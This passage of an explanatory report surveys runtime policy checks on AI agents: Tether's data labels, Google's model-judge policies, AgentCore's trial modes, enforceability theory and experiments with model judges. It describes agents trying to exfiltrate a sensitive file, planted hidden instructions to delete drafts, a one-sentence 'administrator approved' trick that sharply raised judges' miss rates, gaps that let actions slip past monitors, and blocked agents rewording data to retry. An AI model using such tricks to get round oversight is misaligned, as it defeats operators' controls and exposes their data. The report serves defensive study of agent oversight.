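Sistla and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed Tether for agents that work this way. In their main example, a company keeps its inventory in a file called `data/servers.csv`. The agent may read the file for local checks and may upload harmless status reports to an outside site, but the inventory must not leave the company. The agent proposes three commands:

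1. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to the site.
2. Copy `data/servers.csv` over `scratch/report.txt`.
3. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to the site.

The first and third commands are identical, but the monitor should allow the first and block the third. Cedar evaluates only the current request, so it cannot distinguish them. A Dogwood rule could check the history for an earlier copy, but Sistla and colleagues argue that such a rule can follow data only through a fixed number of steps. Tether instead keeps a sensitivity label for every file and updates the labels as data moves.

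Tether first runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into a scratch directory. While it runs, a tracer records its system calls (requests to the operating system to open, read or write something), and a local proxy holds any outgoing network request. Tether uses these records to infer a sequence of abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload, and the policy engine checks each action against the labels. If the engine permits them all, Tether commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

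Write σ(f) for the label on the contents of file f, and let Public rank below Sensitive. A simplified version of the rule is:

Allow upload(f, site) ⇔ σ(f) ⊑ Public

The symbol ⊑ means "is no more sensitive than". A copy from file s to file d changes the label of d:

σ(d) := σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)

Here ⊔ gives the lowest label that covers both of its arguments, which for two ranked labels is the stricter one, and loc(d) is the label on the location of d's folder. If that folder is public, the three commands give these results:

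| Command | Inferred action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First upload | upload(report, site) | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy | copy(inventory, report) | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Second upload | upload(report, site) | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

If the agent first copied the inventory to a temporary file and then from that file to the report, both copies would keep the label and the upload would still fail. The agent could copy and upload a public file.

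Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context, the text the model can see. When the agent reads a file, the context takes on the file's label, and anything the agent writes afterwards inherits it. The copy in the example does not change this label because the inventory never enters the context. If copying a file also changed the context's label, one local copy of a sensitive file could block the agent's unrelated uploads for the rest of the task.

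Tether makes these inferences conservatively. If a script reads one file and then writes another, it infers that data passed between them, even if none did. A search through every file on the machine also opens the secret ones, so Tether counts them as read and may later block harmless actions. Sistla and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of monitoring system calls.

Tether's guarantees, like Cedar's, cover only part of the system. Its developers wrote the policy language in Lean and proved, for example, that adding a permissive rule cannot undo a denial and that a denied action leaves all labels unchanged. These proofs apply to abstract actions, which ordinary code infers from system calls. The developers tested that code on randomly generated workflows but did not prove it correct. An operator also has to trust the operating system's kernel, the tracer, the file-system layer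 and the proxy. The operator supplies the starting labels, so if nobody marks the inventory as sensitive, Tether will permit the upload.

Tether blocked every attack within its scope on two benchmarks, but it cannot detect a harmful change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. It can block background processes and database connections but does not yet track data through them. The prototype decrypts secure web traffic only for simulated sites, and its tracer slowed the experiments considerably.

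A disposable copy would help the refund agent less. Tether can discard a change to a file, but once the proxy has forwarded a permitted request to a payment service, discarding the rest of the command will not reverse the payment. The decision to permit a payment therefore has to be right before the proxy forwards the request.

### Judging the call with a language model

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, use a model judge to enforce rules that the operator writes in ordinary text. In one example from Google Cloud, a rule bars automated refunds above $75, a customer asks for a refund on an $89 order, and the engine rejects the call. The engine does not translate the rule into a policy language, which avoids translation errors such as writing `amount < 500` for "$500 or less". However, the judge interprets the rule anew on each call and may misread it on any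 of them. The operator also can't use the solver to find exactly what an edit to the rule would newly allow.

Google's gateway checks tool calls earlier than AgentCore does. It sits between the agent and its model as well as between the agent and its tools. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the gateway looks up the rules for that agent and sends them to the policy engine with the proposed call and the conversation. The judge then decides whether the call fits what the user asked for and complies with the rules. If the call fails either test, the agent receives a refusal with a reason instead of the call.

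Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. The agent can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts, and its only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. An email to the controller passes, while one to an outside investor breaks the rule. In a third case, the agent reads a document with hidden text that tells it to delete some drafts. No rule mentions deletion, but the judge denies the call because the user never asked for it. A gateway that tested only the arguments would probably have allowed the call, since the agent has permission to delete drafts.

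Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, so she recommends reviewing them before enforcement and keeping other controls in place. She also notes that the engine does not evaluate streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece, and that the judge's only inputs are the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies. The operator has to put facts such as the date of the earnings release into the instructions. Editing the instructions can therefore change the check as well as the agent. If someone deletes the date while tidying the text, the judge can no longer reliably apply the rule about unreleased results, even though the rule has not changed.

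The engine logs a written reason for each verdict. In Google Cloud's sample entry, the judge allows a refund because it matches the user's request and satisfies a rule about the length of order numbers. The entry also shows that the judgement used 1,859 tokens, the units of text model suppliers usually charge for, while a Cedar comparison uses none. The reason is useful for finding a badly worded rule, but it was written by a language model and is weaker evidence of why the call passed than a formal condition that anyone can evaluate again.

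The three designs handle the $120 refund to the wrong customer differently. AgentCore's amount rule permits it. Tether would treat the refund as data going to a payment service and permit it if that service were on its list of approved sites. Google's judge might detect that the conversation concerns another order, though not reliably. Google presents the judge as an addition to access control. For the retailer, that would mean enforcing the $500 limit with a deterministic check and using the judge for questions that a tool call's arguments cannot settle.

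### When the engine fails or gives no answer

An enforcement point also needs a rule for when no decision arrives. It can fail closed, which blocks the action, or fail open, which lets it through. Google Cloud's sample configuration sets `failOpen` to false. For the retailer, failing closed would delay every refund during an outage, but a delayed refund is easier to put right than $700 paid out without approval, which could happen if the enforcement point failed open. The better choice might differ for a tool that only reads order details.

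If an AgentCore engine contains a temporal policy, AWS rejects any request that lacks a session identifier. Other gaps are harder to see. Temporal policies work only if a particular token travels with the request from one component to the next. AWS's own components forward it automatically, but any component the operator adds must do the same. These policies also don't control requests from a gateway to an agent or tool that AWS hosts in a different account or region. Moving an AWS-hosted tool to another region could therefore put it outside the daily refund cap, even if the rule stays the same.

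How timeouts are handled also affects test results. Sistla and colleagues scored a run as fail-open, meaning allowed, if Tether timed out. This is strict for attacks, which then count as misses, but generous for harmless runs, which count as allowed. They report that excluding harmless runs that timed out or had no score barely changed the rate of false blocks.

### Observation before enforcement

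A new rule may block legitimate work, so both suppliers let an operator see what it would do before enforcing it. AgentCore can evaluate a single rule in `LOG_ONLY` mode, where it has no effect on decisions while all other rules still apply. The service then counts how often the rule matched and how often it would have changed the outcome.

Suppose the retailer tests a rule that forbids refunds of $300 or more. In one week the agent proposes 60 such refunds, 10 of them for $500 or more. The rule matches all 60 but would have changed only 50 decisions, because the engine already denies the 10 refunds of $500 or more. The retailer can review those 50 refunds before deciding whether to enforce the rule. AWS says that if the count of changed decisions stays at zero, enforcing the rule will not block current traffic.

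The count has limits. AgentCore tests each trial rule with the active rules but without the other trial rules. If the retailer tries out a rule that permits refunds up to $800 together with one that forbids refunds to new accounts, the first rule's count will include refunds that the second would stop. A count of zero may mean only that nobody attempted a violation that week. And since the trial rule never refuses anything, the retailer doesn't learn how the agent would respond to a refusal, such as by giving up or trying a smaller amount.

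Google offers a dry-run mode in which the judge logs its verdicts but every call proceeds. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* recommends compiling a report of what the controls would have blocked before switching them on. During the dry run, forbidden actions still take effect unless another control stops them, so dry runs suit an agent with low limits or a person in the loop.

In AgentCore, an individual rule can be active while the gateway's connection to the engine is in `LOG_ONLY` mode. The gateway then takes no action on any of the engine's decisions. An assessor who read only the list of policies would see the $500 limit as active even though the agent could exceed it. The certificate therefore has to record the connection's mode as well as the rules, and an assessor should confirm the mode by proposing a refund that the gateway ought to block.

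### Repeated violations and expiring permissions

Twenty denied refunds in a row suggest a problem with the agent or its inputs rather than a one-off mistake. In AgentCore, a temporal policy could block further refunds after a set number of error events. These events include failed tools as well as denied calls, so an outage at the payment service could also trigger the block. As with the refund cap, the count restarts in each new session.

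Delta Air Lines built a switch at the gateway that blocks all traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to the airline's chief architect in MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*. The switch stops the whole agent, including actions that no rule forbids, so the threshold has to be beyond the scores' ordinary variation.

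Referring every doubtful call to a person can produce so many drafts that tired reviewers approve them without reading. Zhu and Wang propose limiting the rate of drafts. They also count an unsafe draft as a failure of authorization, even if nobody has executed it.

Their main proposal is to give the agent less authority in the first place. An operator may let an agent read, export and delete records because different tasks need different powers, but a user who asks to see this month's records has given no reason for an export. Zhu and Wang's gateway turns each request into a short-lived record of what the request justifies, which they call an intent certificate. Despite the name, it is a permission, and no assessor issues it. The gateway removes tools that the request does not need from the list the model sees, then checks each proposed call against the record. The basic constraint is:

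P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)

The left side is what the agent may do for request u, and the right side is everything the operator allows application a to do. The symbol ⪯ means "is no more permissive than". A request can narrow the operator's permissions but never widen them.

The permission is tied to a user, a session and a version of the policy, and the gateway refuses the call if any of these does not match. Longer tasks get a new permission at each stage. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one she approves, the first permission covers only finding and showing them. After she chooses a record, the gateway issues a second permission that covers deleting only that record. For the refund agent, permission to refund the lamp would no longer be available once the customer moved on to a question about delivery.

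Zhu and Wang separate two guarantees. The first is that the agent stays within the operator's permissions. This holds even if the gateway misinterprets the request, provided that every call goes through the gateway and the operator's policy is correct. The second is that the agent stays within what the user asked for, which also requires an accurate interpretation, and that interpretation may come from a language model. In 306 trials with language models on 34 invented tasks, no unsafe action ran to completion, but the gateway accepted unsafe requests at rates between 9% and 27%, all as drafts that were never executed. A further step removed these drafts but substantially reduced the useful work completed. The developers tested their own system on artificial tasks, so the rates are little evidence of how it would perform with real customers, but they show that interpreting the request was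 the weak part of the design.

### How many organisations use runtime checks

ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* cites an April 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation. In it, 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in non-human identities, the accounts that belong to software instead of people. That suggests a growing need for control, but the figure does not measure whether a policy engine or anything else checks what those accounts do.

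MarketBeat reports that Delta keeps its agents under human supervision in addition to the switch at the gateway, and that Cox Automotive paused its wider use of AI to build identity controls and guardrails. Both companies were speaking at AWS's conference, and Delta had helped develop Greenlight. Their accounts show that large firms are building such controls, but two examples from a supplier's customers are no basis for estimating how common the practice is.

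## What theory says a runtime check can enforce

### Rules with a definite moment of violation

A runtime check decides on each action from the actions that came before it. It can't know what the agent will do next, and this limits the rules it can enforce, whatever policy language the operator chooses. The retailer might want both of these rules:

- The agent never refunds more than $1,000 to one customer in a day.
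- The agent eventually emails a confirmation of every refund.

If the agent breaks the first rule, it does so with one particular refund, and nothing it does later can repair the violation. There is no point at which the second rule is definitely broken, because a customer who has waited a month for the email could still receive it tomorrow.

Theorists call a rule of the first kind a safety property. Let P be the set of action sequences that the rule allows, including endless ones, and let x[1..n] be the first n actions of a sequence x. Then:

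P is a safety property ⇔ for every x outside P, some x[1..n] has no continuation in P

The opening x[1..n] is called a bad prefix. "Safety" is a technical term here and does not imply that a rule is good, so a rule that allows refunds only to a thief's account would also be a safety property.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation becomes irreversible after a finite number of steps. Such a monitor sees only what has happened so far in a single run. Under any other rule, some forbidden runs never reach a point where compliance becomes impossible. If the monitor halts such a run, it may stop a program that would have complied, but if it never does, it lets the violation happen.

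A runtime monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose that no customer may wait more than an hour for an answer. This is a safety property because any violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce such a limit if it is counted in program steps instead of seconds, because halting the program stops the count. Basin et al. (2012) refined his account by distinguishing the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

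Rules about leaking information fail for a different reason. Whether an email reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a monitor can check only what the agent did write. According to Schneider, monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that rules leaks out. Tether's file labels work this way, which is why Tether blocks some harmless uploads. Any rule can be replaced by a stricter one in this way, though the strictest possible rule forbids every action.

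### What delaying and adding actions can achieve

A monitor can do more than halt the program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) compared four kinds of monitor. The first can only halt the program, the second can also suppress single actions, and the third can halt the program or insert actions of its own. The fourth, the edit automaton, can halt, suppress and insert. They required every monitor to be sound, meaning that the actions that take effect always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that the monitor does not change the meaning of a run that already obeys the rule.

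Whether the extra powers help depends on timing. If each permitted action must take effect before the program proposes the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of monitor can enforce only safety properties. If a monitor alters a sequence that looks bad so far, it can no longer output the original sequence, even if later actions would have made that sequence good. Ligatti and colleagues note that interactive programs usually need this strict timing because an action must return a value before the program can continue. Agents mostly work this way too, since the model uses the result of one call to choose the next.

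A monitor can hold actions back if they don't have to happen immediately. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker describe an edit automaton that makes a program's actions appear to have succeeded but performs them only when the whole sequence obeys the rule, much as a database commits a transaction. They proved that this method enforces every reasonable "renewal" property, meaning one that allows an endless sequence exactly when it allows infinitely many of its prefixes. ("Reasonable" means that a program can test any finite sequence against the rule and that doing nothing obeys it.) Renewal properties include every safety property and some other rules, such as a rule that any run must eventually include an audit.

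A monitor can pretend to execute an action only if the action's effects stay under the monitor's control. As Ligatti and colleagues explain, it can't pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before checking whether the email is allowed.

### Why a check cannot guarantee the confirmation

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint under review, Ray (2026) applies this theory to agents whose actions are irreversible. Ray calls a runtime check a gate, which can allow an action, block it or replace it with another.

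Suppose a rule requires the agent to eventually confirm every refund by email, and the agent proposes a refund. If the agent later sends the email, the run obeys the rule, so a transparent gate must allow the refund. The gate must make the same decision if the agent never sends the email, because the first action is identical, and then the money is gone and the rule is broken. Blocking the refund or replacing it with a different action would interfere with the run that obeys the rule. Replacing it with an equivalent payment would still leave the rule broken if the email is never sent.

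An edit automaton would hold the refund until the agent proposed the email, then release both. This is hardly practical for the refund agent, because it waits for the payment service's confirmation before it writes the email. The monitor would have to fake that confirmation to get the agent to propose the email.

If each refund needs its own email, even an edit automaton can fail. Suppose the agent issues refunds 1 and 2, sends the email for 1, issues refund 3, sends the email for 2, and so on. Every refund eventually gets its email, but from the first refund onwards at least one still lacks its email, so the monitor never reaches a point where the actions it has held back obey the rule. Ligatti and colleagues use the same pattern, with resources that a program opens and closes, to show that such a rule is not a renewal property.

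The retailer can instead choose a similar rule that is a safety property. For example, a gate can refuse any new refund while an earlier one is unconfirmed. At most one customer can then be left without an email, although that customer may wait forever if the agent stops. The retailer could also have the payment service send the email instead of the agent.

### Two rules that a gate can enforce exactly

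Ray's main example is an assistant that can send email and transfer money. It has three rules:

| Rule | What it forbids | What the gate needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list | Whether the text contains personal data |
| Daily cap | Transferring more than a set total to one recipient in a day | The recipient, the amount, the day and the total so far |
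| Revocation | Sending anything after the user has withdrawn access | Whether the user has withdrawn access |

The daily cap and revocation rules need only facts that software can record. For the daily cap, the gate keeps a daily total for each recipient, using a trusted clock to determine the day. It blocks any transfer that would push the total above the cap, and otherwise adds the amount to the total. The total restarts each day, which Dogwood's 24-hour window can't do. For revocation, the gate needs to store only one flag.

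Ray's main theorem describes every rule that a gate can enforce in this way. Let Good(P) be the finite action sequences that contain no bad prefix of P. For any rule that allows at least one sequence:

A gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property, and a register machine recognises Good(P)

A register machine has a fixed set of states, registers for values such as a user's name, and counters, including separate ones for each recipient. "Enforce" means that the gate is sound and transparent for every possible stream of proposals. The gate is deterministic, works like a register machine, and correctly determines every fact its rules depend on.

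The right-to-left direction of the proof constructs the gate. The gate runs the register machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would put the machine in a bad state. No bad prefix can take effect, so the gate is sound. A run that obeys the rule never puts the machine in a bad state, so the gate never interferes with it.

For the left-to-right direction, suppose a gate enforces P, but P is not a safety property. Then some forbidden sequence x has no bad prefix, so every finite prefix of x is also the start of an allowed sequence. If the agent proposes the actions of x one at a time, transparency therefore requires the gate to allow each one. The gate then allows all of x, which contradicts soundness, so P must be a safety property. The gate also provides the register machine, which runs the gate on a finite sequence and rejects the sequence as soon as the gate refuses an action.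 Ray shows that even a gate that makes random choices can enforce only safety properties.

The theorem matters for re-certification because it covers every stream of proposals, including those from models not yet built. The proof that the gate enforces the daily cap therefore still holds when the model changes, but not if the clock is wrong or the recorded totals miss a transfer. The theorem also applies to AgentSpec, the rule language from an earlier section, as long as its predicates give correct answers.

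### Which rule sets software can analyse in advance

Before deploying a rule set, its author may want to know whether it can ever block anything. Cedar's solver checks this for rules about single requests. Ray shows that for rules with memory, the answer depends on what their counters can do.

If a policy language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero, no program can decide for every rule set whether it will ever block an action. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that blocks an action exactly when a given program halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether programs halt. The gate can still enforce such a rule one action at a time, but nobody can rely on software to analyse it beforehand.

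The question becomes decidable under these conditions:

- Counters only go up.
- Each test compares one counter, with the current amount added if necessary, to a fixed number and never to another counter.
- An action that names a recipient reads and updates only that recipient's counters.
- Separate parts of the rule set do not depend on each other's state.

Under these conditions the problem is in PSPACE, which means a program can solve it with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, though it may take a very long time. The proof treats all totals above a cap as one, because a total's exact value no longer matters once it has passed its cap. The proof also needs to follow only one recipient, because recipients don't affect each other. If any recipient's total can exceed the cap, that recipient's own transfers are enough to show it.

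The daily cap and the revocation rule both meet the conditions. A rule that a customer's refunds may never exceed that customer's purchases does not, because it compares two counters. A cap that restores the allowance when a refund bounces also fails, because its counter has to go down. Software might still be able to analyse these last two rules, but Ray's result does not guarantee it.

A simple daily cap is beyond formal analysis in Dogwood, but Ray's result suggests that it need not be. The result covers only whether a rule can ever fire, and an assessor also wants to know what an edit newly allows. Ray checked the method exhaustively on small cases, but no one has verified the proof by computer.

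### A rule that needs a judge

The personal-data rule is also a safety property, since any violation occurs at a specific email. It is hard to check because no field in the tool call records whether the text contains personal data. The retailer could block all email to people outside the approved list, which would prevent every violation but also stop every harmless message to them. Otherwise it needs a model judge to decide whether each email contains personal data.

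In Ray's setup, the judge gives each proposed action a risk score s between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks the action if s ≥ θ, where θ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Two error rates describe the result:

miss rate β = share of forbidden actions that the gate allows

false-block rate α = share of permitted actions that the gate blocks

Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but produces more misses. For each miss rate there is a lowest achievable false-block rate, which Ray writes as roc(β). The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that no decision rule using the same information can do better. More information can lower roc(β), but only if the judge uses it well.

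One of Ray's experiments tested whether judges use the source of an instruction. It had 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls. In one case of each pair, the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which had no authority. A judge with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored the unauthorised case higher in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and scored both cases equally in the other 108, so the source usually made no difference to its scores.

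### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even a judge with respectable error rates can be wrong about most of the actions it blocks, because forbidden actions are usually rare. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is forbidden, and that the judge catches 90% of forbidden actions and falsely blocks 5% of permitted ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 90 | 10 | 100 |
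| Permitted | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 blocks, or about 1.8%, are correct. If staff review every block, they will overturn nearly all of them and may stop reading carefully. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

Applying the judge more selectively also helps. If the retailer used it only on a riskier group of emails, where 1 in 20 was forbidden, about 49% of its blocks would be correct at the same error rates. Those rates may change, though, because harmless emails in that group probably look more like forbidden ones.

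The misses depend on how often the agent attempts something forbidden. Suppose an episode has H steps, each step is forbidden with probability q, and all steps are independent. Then:

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H

With q = 0.001, β = 0.1 and H = 20, the chance is about 0.2%. If an attacker makes the agent try something forbidden at every step, q is 1 and the chance rises to about 88%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so these figures only illustrate how much repeated attempts can raise the chance.

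### What a conformal guarantee promises

An operator has to choose the threshold from a limited number of examples. Conformal methods do this in a way that gives a guarantee without assuming any particular distribution of scores. Suppose the operator has n examples of forbidden actions and wants at most a share δ of episodes to contain a miss. It computes

k = (n + 1) × δ / H, rounded down

and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score among the examples. If k is zero, the gate blocks everything.

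If the next forbidden action is like the examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The chance that it falls below the k-th lowest example score is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ/H. Over H steps, these chances add up to at most δ.

With 99 examples, single-step episodes and δ = 5%, k is 5, so the gate uses the fifth-lowest score. With 20 steps per episode, the same 99 examples give k = 0 and the gate blocks everything. The operator would need at least 399 examples to avoid this. If only 1 action in 1,000 is forbidden, collecting 399 examples from ordinary traffic would take about 400,000 actions. Ray also describes a version that calibrates on whole episodes and avoids dividing by H, but it requires whole recorded episodes to resemble future ones.

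The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples and over future episodes. An operator with an unlucky set may get a threshold whose miss rate exceeds δ. The guarantee also doesn't limit false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies it.

Its main assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the forbidden examples together with the forbidden actions in operation would not change any probabilities. Replacing the agent's model can break this assumption. The old model might have leaked personal data by pasting a customer's full address into an email, while the new one describes where the customer lives. If the judge gives such descriptions lower scores, the check will miss more forbidden actions even though the judge, the threshold and the rule haven't changed. Ray tested only one agent model, so the experiments don't show how large this effect would be. The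 daily cap needs no calibration, but an assessor who accepted the guarantee for the old model has no basis for extending it to the new one until someone collects forbidden proposals from the new model and repeats the calibration.

### How 23 judges performed

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short texts from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. The 97 ordinary user tasks counted as permitted and the 35 attackers' goals as forbidden. Ray gave the judges only the instruction, without any tool call or history, so the test measures how well they separate these two kinds of text, not how well they would protect a working agent.

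Such separation is commonly measured by the AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random forbidden item above a random permitted one. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models did not consistently do better. Ray compared Gemma-2-9B, which scored 0.813, with the other 22 judges and found that none was clearly better after correcting for the number of comparisons. With so few items, the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

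Each conformal calibration used half of the 35 forbidden items, too few for a target miss rate of 5%, so all 23 judges blocked everything. More examples would fix this. At a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of forbidden items but blocked 78% of permitted ones, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such a judge on an ordinary workload. At a target of 20%, it missed 13.8% of forbidden items, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the data do not confirm that it met the target.

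An attacker can make a judge miss more forbidden items by changing the text it reads. Ray added one short sentence to each forbidden item, claiming that an administrator had already approved it, and kept the threshold at 0.5. Miss rates clearly rose for 8 of the 11 judges tested, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 23% to 80%. The results were inconclusive for the other three, including two Claude models whose miss rates fell slightly.

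In theory, a guarantee can account for such attacks. If no attack within a stated limit can raise the miss rate by more than η at any threshold, the chance of an unsafe episode over H steps is at most δ + Hη. However, this bound is uninformative for 20 steps even when η is only 0.05, because Hη is then 1. Testing a few attack sentences also doesn't establish η, since an untested sentence may work better. The cap and revocation rules are immune to this attack because they don't use the judge.

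### When blocking changes what the agent tries next

All of these measurements treat the agent's proposals as given, but in operation a blocked agent usually tries something else. After the gate blocks an email containing a customer's address, one agent may tell the user that it cannot send the email, while another may reword the address and try again. The records of these two agents can look identical if nothing is ever blocked.

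Ray turns this into a proof with two systems that each run for up to two steps. The judge gives every action the same score and so provides no information, and the operator tolerates no violations. The first proposal is forbidden with probability q, so the gate has to block it. In system A, the next proposal after a block is always harmless. In system B, it is forbidden with probability p, so the gate has to block that one too. The expected number of permitted actions blocked is:

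system A: 1 − q

system B: (1 − q) + (1 − p)

If q is 0.1 and p is 0.5, these come to 0.9 and 1.4. But both systems always continue harmlessly if the gate allows the first action, so recordings made without blocking can't distinguish them. Therefore, no method that uses only such recordings and the judge's scores can find the right cost for both. The same limit applies to AgentCore's `LOG_ONLY` mode, Google's dry runs and Greenlight's replays.

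A second model shows why a gate should keep a record of its own decisions. After a block, the agent makes another proposal, which always gets the same low score. This second proposal is forbidden with probability 0.6 if the first scored high, but only 0.02 if the first scored low. If at most 5% of episodes may be unsafe, the best gate that records the first score blocks an average of 0.551 permitted actions per episode. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step blocks 0.863, and the best with one fixed threshold blocks 1.137. These results are exact, but the model is invented, so they don't show how large the benefit would be for a real agent.

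Ray then ran a real agent with the gate in place. A 7-billion-parameter model worked through 949 AgentDojo episodes under attack, first with no gate and then with each of two judges, which used different thresholds:

| Judge in the gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

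The smaller judge prevented most attacks, but only by blocking more than three-quarters of all calls. In the 560 office-work episodes, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it cut the task completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's overall effect on attacks was not statistically significant. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the earlier test, scored fairly well on recorded text, but with a working agent it did not significantly reduce attacks at any of three thresholds in two parts of the benchmark. In the banking part, it blocked up to 35% of calls, yet successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 of 144.

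In a separate run, Ray compared the same 389 episodes with and without a gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can steer the agent into new violations. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than Ray claims, because the agent's behaviour also varied between ungated runs. On the same episodes, 45 attacks succeeded in the first ungated run and 38 in the second. Some of the 5 or 22 attacks that succeeded only with a gate may reflect the same variation, and repeated ungated runs would show how much to expect.

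## What experiments show about blocking violations

In Ray's test with a working agent, the judge that stopped most attacks also blocked more than three-quarters of all calls. Reported results for coded rules are much better, and in several experiments no violation got through. But the people who wrote the rules had usually seen the test tasks, and each experiment used its own method of counting violations.

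### AgentSpec's handwritten rules

Wang and colleagues tested their rule language, AgentSpec, on three kinds of agent. The first writes and runs Python programs. They gave it 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as reading sensitive files or installing untrusted software. They report that their 25 rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions.

The detailed results are less clear. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, and the agent's code, when inspected, did not contain the fault the instruction had asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 attempts, or 91%. Wang and colleagues reviewed the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless and let them run. The test included no ordinary programming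 tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would wrongly block normal work.

The household robot faced ten categories of hazard, such as fire and breakage. Without rules, it carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the category. With 12 rules, it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The driving agent obeyed the law in all eight scenarios tested, but Wang and colleagues took the scenarios and the rules from the same earlier project.

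The checks take almost no time. Evaluating a rule's conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds on average. The 2.83 milliseconds do not include the time a person or a language model needs to respond when a rule fires.

Wang and colleagues wrote the code rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of its risks, so they knew which hazards the rules would be tested on. They mention setting aside nine-tenths of the risky cases for testing, but the results for the handwritten code rules cover all 30 cases in every category. Those rules therefore don't appear to have had a separate test set. The experiment is good evidence that AgentSpec can express rules for known hazards and enforce them with little overhead, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar hazards the same rules would catch.

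### Four checks on an airline agent

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured whether checks help an agent finish its work. Their agent served airline customers in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer and each task defines the correct final state of the booking database. The agent has a written policy to follow, but the tools don't enforce all of it. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel a booking even when the policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

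Reddy and colleagues added four deterministic checks, which compared each proposed change with the current records:

- A booking must be eligible for cancellation.
- A baggage change must respect the free allowance.
- The number of passengers must stay the same.
- The agent must have read a record before changing it.

When a check blocked a call, the database didn't change and the agent received a reason, so it could try something else. If a check crashed, the call went ahead.

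The agent, running on gpt-4o-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model, attempted 50 tasks five times each. The checks raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Reddy and colleagues then ran every task 15 more times with new random seeds and found almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five original attempts rose from 8% to 26%. This consistency matters to an operator because a real customer gets only one attempt. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something. The small improvement in the other 24 could be due to chance.

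The runs with new seeds make luck an unlikely explanation for the gain, but they used the same 50 tasks. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the checks from the policy and tested them on those tasks, without holding any back. The gain also depends on how often the tasks push the agent toward breaking the policy. It was 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they often do.

To find out which checks helped, Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution. If the solution contained the call, they counted the block as false. They also removed one check at a time from a set of five, which included a candidate they later dropped:

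| Check | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Record read first | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy (dropped) | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

They conclude that the cancellation check produced nearly all of the gain, because it was the only check whose removal lowered success. However, removing it lowered success by only 2 points, while all four checks together had raised it by 12, so the evidence for "nearly all" is weaker than it sounds. The evidence against the baggage check is much stronger, because 40 of its 42 blocks stopped a call that the correct solution required. The check was deterministic, so it would repeat those mistakes until someone corrected the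 rule.

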